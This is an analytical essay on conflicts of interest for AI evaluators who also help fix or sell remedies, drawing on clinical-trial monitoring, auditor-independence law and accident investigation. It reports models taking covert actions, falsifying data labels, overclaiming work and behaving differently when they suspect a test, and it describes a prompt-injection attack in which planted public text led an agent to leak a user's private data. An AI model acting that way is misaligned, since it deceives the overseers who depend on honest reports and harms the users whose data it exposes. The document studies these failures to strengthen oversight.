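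The Maryland judges also distrusted the university's ethics board, which had to approve the study. The board had suggested describing the children in modern houses as gaining a benefit, and the court thought this was a way to get around federal rules. It called such boards "in-house organs" and thought they generally lacked objectivity because they cared less about an experiment's ethics than about its success.

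Many drug trials have a more independent check, the data monitoring committee. *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, describes how these committees should work. In many trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is receiving the new drug, and the sponsor, usually the company developing it, shouldn't see how patients on the drug compare with the others until the trial ends. The committee is often the only body that sees this comparison while the trial is running, and it recommends whether the sponsor should continue, change or stop the trial.

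Members should have no other role in the trial. They shouldn't recruit or treat its patients, or decide whether a patient's chest pain counts as a heart attack, which is a job for a separate group that doesn't know who received the drug. Apart from their fee, members should have no financial ties to the sponsor. People with strong views about the treatment are usually unsuitable too.

The FDA also says the committee should not redesign the trial after seeing the comparison. Suppose a trial records ten unrelated outcomes and the drug affects none of them. If each outcome has a 5% chance of looking better by luck, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. Someone who saw the results halfway through could make that outcome the trial's main goal, and the drug could easily appear to work.

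An AI researcher faces this problem when she writes a prompt after studying the answers a chatbot got wrong. She will naturally choose words that correct those answers. If she then tests the prompt on the same questions, it will probably look better than it is. She can avoid this by testing it on new questions, or by asking a colleague who hasn't seen the original questions to write the prompt.

The FDA gives four reasons for keeping the committee independent. Independence prevents the sponsor's interests from influencing the committee, makes the committee more objective, and may protect the sponsor from a conflict of interest. It also lets the sponsor change the trial in response to outside evidence without anyone suspecting that the interim results guided the change.

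The committee can still suggest remedies, such as dropping a dose that is harming patients or making changes that the trial's designers planned in advance. When a change responds to outside evidence, the FDA prefers the sponsor or the trial's steering committee to propose it. So these committees are a reason to keep evaluators out of the repair work, but not to stop them from suggesting what might help.

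The FDA acknowledges that strict independence could leave a committee badly informed, because the people who know most about a disease have usually worked with others in the field. It therefore lets the sponsor and the trial's doctors attend open sessions on matters such as recruitment, while the committee discusses the comparison between treatment groups in closed sessions. An AI evaluator could similarly discuss a failure with the developer while keeping some of her test questions private.

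The comparison is weakest on what happens after the committee gives its advice. Committee members can leave treatment to others because every patient in the trial already has doctors. The sponsor doesn't have to follow the advice, but it must investigate any recommendation about serious side effects, which it may then have to report to the FDA. An AI developer that receives an outsider's report may have no such obligation, and its users have no equivalent of the patients' doctors.

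### Feedback with and without a plan

A researcher who only reports a failure is relying on the report to change what people do. Medical researchers have tested this many times through audit and feedback, in which someone measures how well health professionals follow a standard and tells them the result. Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues reviewed 292 randomised trials in *Audit and feedback* (2025) for Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical trials. Most of the trials involved doctors, and they most often concerned prescriptions or tests.

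Feedback usually helped a little. In the 177 trials that allowed a direct comparison with no feedback, the median improvement was 2.7 percentage points. If 60 of every 100 patients had been getting the recommended care, about 63 would get it afterwards. About a quarter of the results showed no improvement, and another quarter showed gains of at least 8.6 points. The average was 6.2 points when larger trials were given more weight.

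Trials tended to show larger gains when the feedback came with an action plan, or when it gave doctors a target by comparing them with top performers or a benchmark. But this evidence comes from meta-regression, a statistical comparison between different trials, and nobody randomly chose which trials would include a plan. Researchers who wrote one may also have worked with more motivated hospitals or supported the doctors better in other ways. Ivers and colleagues adjusted for the doctors' initial performance and the number of other kinds of help they received, but they couldn't adjust for every difference between trials. They call the analysis exploratory and want further research to confirm it.

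The same analysis found that repeated feedback was associated with smaller gains than feedback given once, which the reviewers had not expected. Doctors may stop reading the reports after the first few, or researchers may repeat their feedback when the problem is hard to fix. The trials can't easily separate these explanations, and the finding about action plans has the same weakness.

Earlier trials offered little material for a better comparison. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science* analysed 62 of them and found that 38 gave doctors neither a goal nor an action plan, and only three gave them both.

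In trials that directly compared two kinds of feedback, feedback worked better when it showed doctors how they compared with their peers. It also worked better when it was designed to help them pick out the most important problems and act on them. The second finding gives some support to researchers who want to offer more than a list of failures. But this kind of feedback is still advice, and the trials don't show whether a ready-made tool would have helped more.

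Doctors are also an imperfect comparison for AI companies. A doctor who learns that she prescribes too many antibiotics can prescribe fewer the next day, while an engineer who reads an outside evaluator's report may need months and a manager's permission to retrain a model. The reviewers also found that feedback had larger effects when it involved a respected colleague the doctor already knew, and an outside evaluator is often a stranger to the company.

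The companies named in the Gender Shades audit cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by far more than feedback usually achieves in medicine. They had more room to improve than many doctors do, and they were under press scrutiny. But the audit also set each company's results beside its competitors', the kind of feedback that did better in the direct comparisons. The tenancy researcher could do the same without writing a fix, by putting the same questions to three rival advice services and publishing their error rates together.

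## Rules that keep auditors from fixing what they audit

A drug trial's monitoring committee can recommend dropping a dangerous dose, but its members don't treat the patients. Company auditors work under a similar rule. Investors rely on an auditor's opinion of a company's accounts, so American law bars the auditor from selling the company certain other services, such as bookkeeping. Congress tightened that law in 2002, after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditor had earned more from its other work for Enron than from the audit.

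### Enron's auditor and its other work

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited Enron from the mid-1980s. During the 1990s, it also took over much of Enron's internal audit, which checks a company's controls from the inside. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the external audit and $27 million for other services.

The self-review threat was clearest in Enron's deals with LJM and Chewco, partnerships run by Enron employees that helped the company keep debts and losses out of its accounts. The Powers report (2002), from a committee of Enron's board, found that Andersen had billed Enron $5.7 million for advice on the deals, on top of its regular audit fees. Andersen's auditors then had to judge whether Enron had accounted properly for deals on which their own firm had advised. In November 2001, Enron admitted overstating its profits for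 1997 to 2000 by nearly $600 million. It filed for bankruptcy the next month.

Andersen also had a simpler reason to be lenient, which was that it didn't want to lose the client. The $52 million was well under 1% of its worldwide revenue, but Enron mattered far more to the Houston partners who ran the account. At a meeting in February 2001, senior partners discussed whether to keep Enron, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. The next month, Andersen took one of its accounting experts off Enron matters after Enron complained about him.

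None of this proves that the consulting caused the bad audits. Andersen might have been just as lenient for the $25 million audit fee alone.

An AI evaluator can have either problem without the other. The tenancy researcher who gives away her two-line prompt has no fees to lose, but next year she will be testing her own fix. A firm that charges developers for tests and never suggests fixes doesn't review its own work, though it probably wants the developers to hire it again.

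### What section 201 bans

Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) names eight kinds of service that an auditor may not sell to a public company it audits:

- bookkeeping
- designing or installing financial information systems
- valuations and opinions on whether a price is fair
- actuarial work
- running the internal audit
- management or human resources work
- acting as a broker, investment adviser or investment bank
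- legal services, and expert services unrelated to the audit

The regulator that the Act created for auditors can ban other services. Services that are still legal, such as most tax advice, need advance approval from the members of the company's board who oversee the audit.

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, wrote the detailed rules in 2003. It explained that auditors should not audit their own work or act as the client's management or advocate. The ban on the first five services doesn't apply if it is reasonable to conclude that the auditor won't have to audit the results.

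These rules would have barred Andersen from running Enron's internal audit. They might not have stopped its advice on LJM and Chewco, because auditors may still discuss with a client how to account for a deal.

The Act also limits personal ties between auditors and the companies they audit. The partner who leads an audit must hand it over to another partner after five years. If a company hires its finance chief from the audit firm's team, the firm can't audit that company for a year.

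### Evidence on consulting fees

Congress acted before researchers had much evidence that consulting fees bias audits. American companies had only begun to disclose those fees in 2001, and the first large studies had conflicting results.

In *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (2002), Frankel, Johnson and Nelson used the disclosures of about 3,000 companies to look for signs that managers had adjusted profits. The signs were unusually large accruals, which are income or costs recorded before any cash changes hands, and profits that only just met or beat analysts' forecasts. Both were more common at companies that paid their auditors more for non-audit services, and less common at companies that paid more for the audit itself.

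An auditor has to warn investors when a client may not survive another year, and clients dislike these warnings. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied more than a thousand companies in financial distress and found that auditors with large consulting fees were no less likely to give the warning. They suggested that auditors had more to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than from an unhappy client.

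Both findings could be right. An auditor who fails to warn of a bankruptcy may soon be in court, but nobody may ever notice that she accepted an optimistic estimate of next year's bad debts. However, when Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) repeated the accruals analysis in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?* with measures that better accounted for each company's performance, much of the association disappeared.

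*Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) comes closest to testing the self-review threat, because it examines each kind of service separately. It compared companies that had to correct their published accounts between 1995 and 2000 with similar companies that did not. Corrections were not significantly more common where the auditor had been paid to design financial systems or run the internal audit, the services most likely to leave auditors reviewing their own work. They were less common where the auditor had sold tax services, perhaps because auditors learn something useful about a company's accounts by doing its taxes. They were more common where the auditor had sold some unspecified services.

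*A review of archival auditing research* (DeFond and Zhang, 2014) found little evidence in the later studies that providing other services made audits worse, though investors did seem to trust the auditors less. However, most of those studies could only examine services that were still legal. Companies also choose how much consulting to buy, and those that buy a lot may differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

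A small experiment suggests that auditors may be biased even when they sell no consulting. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes giving working auditors several ambiguous accounting cases. Some auditors imagined that the company had hired them, and others that an outside investor had. The first group was about 30% more likely to approve the accounts, though none of the auditors had income at stake or had helped prepare the accounts. If this also happens in real audits, a ban on selling fixes leaves a good deal of bias in place.

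The accounting evidence gives only modest support to the fear that offering a fix will corrupt an AI evaluator's next test, and more support to the fear that other people will think it has.

### Recommending a change and making it

Even strict independence rules let auditors give advice. Suppose an auditor finds that one employee can both approve and pay an invoice. She may recommend splitting the job between two people, but she may not install a new payment system and then give an opinion on whether it works. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2003 rules, making recommendations about a company's controls is a normal part of an audit, but designing the controls is a banned service.

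The international code of ethics for accountants makes the same exception. Since its 2021 revision, it has barred auditors of listed companies and similar bodies from providing other services that might create a self-review threat. They may still advise on matters that come up during the audit, as long as they don't take over management's decisions.

The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) goes further and requires auditors to give advice. Under Article 37, the largest online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit every year. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the report must recommend specific measures and a timetable.

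Accident investigators give advice too, but have no power to enforce it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) works out why planes crash and trains collide, then recommends changes to whoever can make them. Since 1975, it has been fully independent of the Department of Transportation, whose agencies write the safety rules. If the board wrote those rules, it would sometimes investigate crashes that its own rules had failed to prevent.

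| Rule or body | What it keeps separate | Advice | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 201 and the 2003 rules | Auditors may not sell the listed services to audit clients | Auditors may suggest better controls | Management decides |
| Article 37 | No other services on the audited matters for 12 months before or after the audit | Auditors must recommend measures unless the opinion is positive | Adopt a plan within a month, or give reasons and alternatives |
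| NTSB | The board does not write or enforce safety rules | The board recommends changes | The Department of Transportation must reply within 90 days |

Auditors who can only recommend a fix may wait decades for it. The NTSB began recommending automatic systems to stop trains in 1970, after a fatal collision in Connecticut. Congress required them in 2008, and the railways finished installing them in 2020. By the board's count, such systems could have prevented more than 150 accidents that killed over 300 people in the meantime. Still, the board says recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations.

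Limiting auditors to advice does not remove self-review altogether either. Article 37 lets the same firm audit a platform for ten consecutive years, so the firm will often have to judge whether its own recommendation from the previous year worked, and it has a reason to overlook bad advice. But the platform decided whether to follow that advice, and could choose another measure if it explained why. The auditor is therefore less committed to the result than if it had built the system for a fee.

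Recommending a fix is harder to distinguish from making it when the fix is a prompt. Advice to split a job between two employees still leaves someone with weeks of work, but the researcher's two lines are both her recommendation and the finished repair. The advice service could paste them in without thinking. A more useful question is who chose to adopt the prompt, tested it on the live service and will change it when the model changes. If the service does all that, the researcher has only given advice that is ready to use. If she logs in each month to adjust the wording, she is running part of the product, and someone else should test it.

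### What AI's independence standards cover

AI evaluators have begun to write their own independence rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published a standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, founded and chairs the forum, according to the lab's *Governance* page.

AEF-1 asks evaluators to confirm that the developer doesn't control their organisation or finances, and to disclose conflicts of interest. A checklist asks whether anyone on the evaluation is also working for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this question misses people who have just left the company, recently consulted for it or hope to join it. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks about the previous 48 months.

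Bak-Coleman gives real examples. One researcher had consulted for OpenAI on how AI persuades people and is listed as a contributor to the safety document for GPT-4o. He later coauthored a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Another person was working on METR's assessment of Anthropic while talking to Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks, but could still answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. Neither example shows that anyone softened a finding.

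The AI Evaluator Forum asked for more in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. More than 100 signatories called for evaluators that AI companies don't own or govern, that have no "other significant commercial business" with those companies, and that receive no reward that depends on their findings. Joy Buolamwini, who led the Gender Shades audits, signed the letter.

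The condition on commercial business resembles section 201, and at least one current evaluator may not meet it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture as one of its evaluators. Accenture also has a partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude. Anthropic's own test is that evaluators shouldn't hold its equity or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm as large as Accenture might pass that test and still fail the forum's.

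The most detailed proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. It calls for auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and for a waiting period before people move between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction. It also calls for standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for a friendly auditor. Audit reports would include recommendations as well as conclusions, so the proposal, like Article 37, treats advice as part of an auditor's job.

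The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is less helpful on this question. Under it, developers of the most powerful models should bring in qualified independent evaluators unless, for example, they searched early and found nobody suitable. The qualifications it lists are expertise, good information security and a promise of confidentiality. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* introduces a report on its AI Office's workshop on both qualifications and independence.

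Most of these safeguards deal with money, ownership and jobs. They would catch a company that sells repairs to the developer it evaluates, but the tenancy researcher could give away her prompt and still satisfy nearly all of them. At most, she would have to disclose it as a conflict of interest. Adding a checklist question such as "Have you helped to design or repair anything that this evaluation tests?" would cover her case directly.

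Evaluators also disagree about how to avoid depending on fees. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research charges clients a fair market price but refuses payment that depends on the results, and it turns down other grants and investments from the companies it evaluates. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its current work there. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests that AI companies pay into a common fund instead. A fund would make it harder for a company to punish an unwelcome report by withholding the next contract, though it wouldn't prevent self-review.

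### The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, evaluators began working inside two leading AI companies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, office space and access to internal tools. METR publishes its own conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto them.

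Anthropic can, however, remove evidence. It had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

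The announced terms give METR no part in repairs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described the job in September as checking that the company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents and helping to assess the alignment of models and training. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this description and argues that METR could not do the job. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. So evaluators can have a serious independence problem even if they make no repairs.

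On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The organisations will publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

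Three of the four have ordinary evaluation work. Apollo Research, which earlier worked with OpenAI to test the company's training against scheming, is sending six people for four months. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the six will look for signs that models try to undermine the methods meant to align or control them. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own checks may have missed, and expects to test OpenAI's monitoring again.

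Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, but it may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

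Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, has a different job, which OpenAI describes as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he welcomes it because it gives OpenAI more help.

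Goodfire is arguably still only advising, since OpenAI's researchers make the improvements. But debugging a training run with the people running it is much closer to repair than writing a recommendation at the end of an audit. If OpenAI later wanted an independent opinion on that run, Goodfire would be a poor choice. Calling all four organisations assessors makes this harder to see.

The published terms otherwise leave repairs to OpenAI. In September, the company set out principles for its assessors that included time for it to fix problems before anyone publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* reserves coordinated disclosure mainly for flaws that attackers could exploit and that have a specific, feasible fix. It puts most unreliable or harmful behaviour in a second category. The tenancy chatbot's wrong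 deadlines would belong in that second category, and waiting for OpenAI or anyone else to repair them before publishing would be harder to justify.

Redaction also limits how much an embedded evaluator's advice can help others. Suppose Transluce found that changing one kind of training example made a model more honest. It could tell OpenAI, but it might not be able to publish the details. Other companies could then keep making the same mistake, and outsiders couldn't check whether the advice was good. An outside researcher sees far less of the model, but if she publishes a system prompt as a fix, anyone can test it.

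### What strict separation costs

Critics of strict separation reply that it wastes expertise. Few organisations can examine the most advanced models, and METR is already working with both Anthropic and OpenAI. The people who can find an obscure failure are often among those best able to fix it. If they may never do both, they must choose between helping the developer fix its models and evaluating those models for the public.

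They can also argue that auditors who stay away from repairs understand the system less well. Companies that bought tax services from their auditors had a lower rate of corrections, which fits this view. In AI, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss dangers that arise during training or internal use. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* makes a similar case for giving evaluators access to a company's systems, documents and staff.

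These are good arguments for giving auditors access, but auditors can have access without making repairs. METR can read Anthropic's internal documents without rewriting its training code. The NTSB makes a similar separation when it invites manufacturers and airlines to join its investigations. Their engineers know the aircraft best and help establish the facts, but the board decides on the cause without them.

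Researchers learn some things from repair work that they can't learn from access alone. A researcher who has tried ten prompts knows a lot about why nine of them failed, and she can write that down for the developer without taking responsibility for the tenth. But when nobody else has the skill to build the fix, users have to wait if a rule bars her from building it.

A narrower rule would leave more auditors available. Suppose five groups can test for a certain kind of deception, and two of them help a developer to reduce it. Banning both from all work with that developer for a year would leave only three of the five to audit it. Article 37's ban covers only services related to the matters under audit, so a similar rule would stop the two groups from testing the developer's models for deception but let them examine its security. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could also subcontract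 or form consortia, which would help when no single organisation has all the skills needed.

American heart associations use a milder rule for the panels that write treatment guidelines, according to Bak-Coleman. A doctor with ties to a company that makes a relevant or competing drug can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. Similarly, the tenancy researcher could tell next year's evaluators what her prompt was meant to do and where she expects it to fail, but the evaluators would write the new questions and score the answers.

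## Evaluators who help build or sell the remedy

Like Goodfire, Apollo Research is one of OpenAI's embedded assessors and has helped with repairs. In 2025 Apollo, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI on training meant to reduce it. Apollo has since begun offering a product that monitors companies' AI agents for misbehaviour. Finding flaws and selling protection is a common combination in computer security, where a firm may announce a flaw and promote its own product in the same post.

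### Written principles against deception

Apollo Research focuses on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In 2024, it showed in controlled tests that leading models could do this (Apollo Research, *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities*, 2026). The following year, it worked with OpenAI to find out how far training could prevent scheming.

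Nobody can observe a secret goal directly, so the researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports such actions in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

A developer that penalises a model whenever it catches a covert action might teach the model to hide such actions better, just as people punished for cheating sometimes get better at hiding it. The researchers instead used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to read written principles and reason about them before it acts. The first principle prohibited covert actions and strategic deception. Others required the model to report any breach, to treat doubtful cases as breaches, and to refuse a task and raise the problem openly if it could not comply.

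The researchers hoped that a model trained this way would apply the principles in new situations. They tested this with 26 evaluations containing more than 180 test environments, which different researchers had built independently so that the tests would not resemble the training. The trained models quoted the principles in their reasoning on new tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, though rare but serious failures remained.

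OpenAI also tried the training on its own set of conversations resembling ordinary ChatGPT use. In some, a model might falsely claim to have improved a user's code. Deception fell by slightly more than half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. The two results are not directly comparable because OpenAI measured them differently, but it acknowledged that it did not fully understand why the second improvement was so much smaller.

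### What the models knew about the tests

One possible reason is that the models increasingly recognised when someone was testing them. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the models' written reasoning, and rarer when they inserted such thoughts. The training against scheming had made the models more aware of tests, but so had ordinary reinforcement learning.

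A rough calculation with invented awareness rates illustrates how much this could distort the result. Suppose o3 never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and that it recognised 20% of the tests before the training and 60% afterwards. Among the runs where it did not recognise the test, it must then have acted covertly in about 16% before the training to reach 13% overall, and in 1% afterwards to reach 0.4% overall. The training would therefore have made o3 about sixteen times less likely to act covertly in those runs, which is still a large improvement but roughly half the published one.

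Under the same assumptions, awareness could explain the entire drop only if the trained o3 recognised more than 97% of the tests. That seems unlikely if its written reasoning is a good guide to what it noticed. But researchers can count only the suspicions that appear in that reasoning, and OpenAI says the results depend on being able to read and trust it.

Another difficulty is that if a model seems to stop acting covertly, more test runs would not show whether it has become honest or has learned to hide its covert actions better, because both look the same from outside. This makes it especially important who evaluates the model.

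### What Apollo added, and what it gave up

According to the last paragraph of OpenAI's account, OpenAI led most of the training. Apollo led the evaluations and analysis, but it also built training environments and connected its tools to OpenAI's systems. Both teams had the training and test data.

In return for its involvement, Apollo got access that few outsiders have. OpenAI gave it rate-limited access to the hidden reasoning of o3 and o4-mini because the method required it. Apollo also brought detailed knowledge of the failure. Engineers who had never studied scheming might have trained the model until the visible lies stopped, then concluded that the problem was fixed.

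Apollo led the assessment of a method it had helped develop, which created a self-review threat. Even an honest evaluator can go wrong in this position. Someone who designs training scenarios tends to have particular kinds of deception in mind, and may overlook the same unusual kinds in both the scenarios and the tests. Having different researchers build the tests reduced this risk, although they may all have worked for Apollo or OpenAI.

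The published results contain little sign that Apollo went easy on the method. The finding about test awareness, which most weakens the thirtyfold claim, came from the analysis that Apollo led. Its later work for OpenAI also includes some unwelcome conclusions. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* summarises its September 2026 assessment of GPT-6 Astra, which falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in 41–51% of samples and Apollo had only three days with the model.

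Earlier, in July, Apollo had found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. Both findings can be true, since a model may often falsify labels without being able to cause a catastrophe. But the comparison is reassuring only if the other models are safe. None of these later assessments retested the 2025 training.

In its November announcement of the embedded pilot, Apollo Research described that study slightly differently, writing that the joint work had "stress-tested OpenAI's training interventions". This description is mostly fair, because OpenAI did most of the training, but it leaves out the training environments that Apollo built.

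The omission matters more now that Apollo is one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. Apollo will examine, among other claims, the claim that training gave OpenAI's models no incentive to subvert their developer's controls. OpenAI has promised Apollo the records of training interventions, according to terms quoted by Mowshowitz. It is unclear whether OpenAI still uses a version of the 2025 method. If it does, Apollo will again be partly judging its own work, and readers of its report should know that.

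### Apollo's company and its product

Apollo Research began as a project under a fiscal sponsor, an organisation that handles money and legal matters for others. In December 2024, it was still looking for philanthropists who would commit to recurring seven-figure donations, and fundraising took up much of its leaders' time (Apollo Research, 2024).

In January 2026, Apollo Research announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It explained that demand for its tests was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a non-profit (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised money from investors led by the firm 50Y. None of the listed investors is a developer whose models Apollo tests, which is consistent with its rule against taking investments from those developers. Philanthropy still supports its governance work and some of its research.

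The company's product, Watcher, checks what a coding agent is about to do and blocks actions that look risky. When Apollo Research launched it in February, *Introducing Watcher for AI oversight* described more than twenty kinds of failure that the product could detect, including deception and dangerous code. A job advertisement, *Apollo Research is hiring across Watcher product engineering*, adds overclaiming, which Greenblatt had spent months trying to suppress with checklists. A researcher with Greenblatt's problem could now install Watcher instead of writing his own reviewers.

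It is harder to say how well the tool would work for him. Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve* says Apollo tuned Watcher using tens of thousands of records of real coding agents and tested it extensively on its own datasets. It gives no error rates, though a user needs to know how many dangerous actions Watcher misses and how many harmless ones it blocks. The basic version is free, so an outside researcher could measure both without Apollo's permission.

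Watcher also competes with some of the systems Apollo evaluates. Apollo Research's *Apollo's product vision* (2026) lists related work from 2026 in which Apollo looked for weaknesses in the monitors that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own coding agents, and began helping OpenAI fix the ones it found. A harsh report on either monitor would be good advertising for Watcher, while a mild one might please a client. There is no reason to expect these opposing incentives to cancel out.

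Apollo Research refuses payment that depends on its findings, keeps people with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation, and turns down work that would misrepresent its results. It published these rules two months before it announced its change of legal form. As part of that change, it introduced a separate product team and "mission seats" on the board for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put its mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo holds the first mission seat, one of three seats on the board.

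The published rules don't cover an evaluator who assesses a method she helped develop or a product that competes with her employer's. The separate product team may help a little with the second problem. But Apollo set up that team to turn research into products, so it presumably wants the two teams to share much of what they learn.

Apollo replies that safety tools lag far behind what the risks require, and that catching up will take more money than a non-profit can easily raise. In *The case for AGI safety products*, its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, names several other firms that combine these roles, such as Irregular, which builds both evaluations and security products. He also mentions that non-profit bodies developed Inspect and Docent, two tools for testing models and examining agents, but he thinks companies could have built them too. That is probably true, but the tools are also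 evidence that an evaluator can provide useful software without selling it.

### Invariant Labs and the GitHub connector

Invariant Labs, a security firm in Zurich, promoted its products much more directly. GitHub is a site where programmers store and share code, and its official connector lets an AI agent read and change a user's projects there. The firm's *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) showed that an attacker could trick the agent into revealing information from the user's private projects by leaving instructions in a public place where the agent might read them. In a demonstration with Claude Opus 4, the agent gave away a user's salary and plans to move abroad.

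The danger came from letting an agent read untrusted text while it also had access to private information, not from a flaw in the connector's code, so Invariant warned that GitHub could not solve the problem alone. It recommended that users limit the agent to the projects it needed and monitor what it did. It suggested Invariant Guardrails for limiting access, with an example rule that restricts an agent to one project per session, and its scanner, MCP-scan, for monitoring. It also twice invited companies to contact it about joining an early access programme.

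Most of the report would have been just as useful without the products. A user who had read only the description of the flaw could have given the agent access to fewer projects the same day, or gone back to approving each action herself. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* notes that careful approval avoids the problem, although the researchers suspected that many users had told their agents to stop asking for permission.

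Invariant's commercial interest is clearest in how it described the alternatives to Guardrails. It said that ordinary access permissions were often too rigid, that safety training had not protected Claude, and that many existing detectors failed to catch the attack. These claims may all be correct, and the Claude demonstration supports part of them. But each also makes Guardrails look more necessary, and Invariant gave no figures for the detectors or for Guardrails.

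The example rule has drawbacks that a test could have measured. It would stop an agent from copying a correction from one of a programmer's projects to another, because the agent would need to open both. The rule also covers only actions on GitHub projects, so it wouldn't catch an agent that sent private information somewhere else. Invariant said that the rule preserved full functionality "within authorized boundaries", which is true only for someone whose tasks each involve a single project.

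Commercial interest can fund good failure reports as well as biased remedies. Invariant used the security analyser it was developing to find the flaw, and the attack was among the first the tool discovered. If the firm had not been building a product, it might never have looked for the flaw.

Less than three months later, GitHub (2025) began checking the connector's traffic with public projects for secrets such as passwords and access keys, free of charge. It is unclear whether Invariant's report prompted this. The check could stop an agent from publishing a password, but probably not a salary or a plan to emigrate, which don't look like credentials. Users who wanted to prevent such leaks still had to restrict the agent or find another tool.

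### Four safeguards

An evaluator who also builds or sells a remedy can make her judgement easier to trust by disclosing her interest, releasing enough for others to check the remedy, having a different team retest it, and rotating people so that nobody assesses what they built. The table shows which of these steps Apollo, OpenAI and Invariant described when they announced their work.

| Safeguard | Training study | Watcher | Invariant's report |
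|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed interest | Yes, including who did what | Yes, as Apollo's own product | Yes, as Invariant's own products |
| Open release | Paper, sample transcripts and shortened principles | Free to use | Example rule, with a link to the full version |
| Retest by a different team | None described | None described | None described |
| Rotation of roles | Partial: different researchers built the tests | Partial: separate product team | None described |

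Disclosure is the easiest of the four and the least informative about the remedy. Invariant's report makes it obvious that the company sold Guardrails, which gives readers a reason to look for better evidence but doesn't tell them whether Guardrails works.

Open release makes that evidence possible. Invariant's rule is short, and a security researcher could try it on a test account in an afternoon. The maintainers in Patch the Planet can also test a patch before they merge it. The training study is harder to check. An outsider could train an open-weight model on the same principles, but to verify the 0.4% figure she would need OpenAI's trained version of o3 and its hidden reasoning. OpenAI included the new scheming tests in a trial exchange of safety evaluations between AI companies. This lets other developers use the tests but not check the trained models.

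A proper retest would therefore need OpenAI's help. METR is already working inside the company and could do it. OpenAI could supply the original and trained versions of a model without saying which was which, and METR could write scenarios that neither Apollo nor OpenAI had seen. METR would have to record how often each version suspected a test and how often it acted covertly. It would also need several thousand runs, because a rate of 0.4% means only about four covert actions per thousand.

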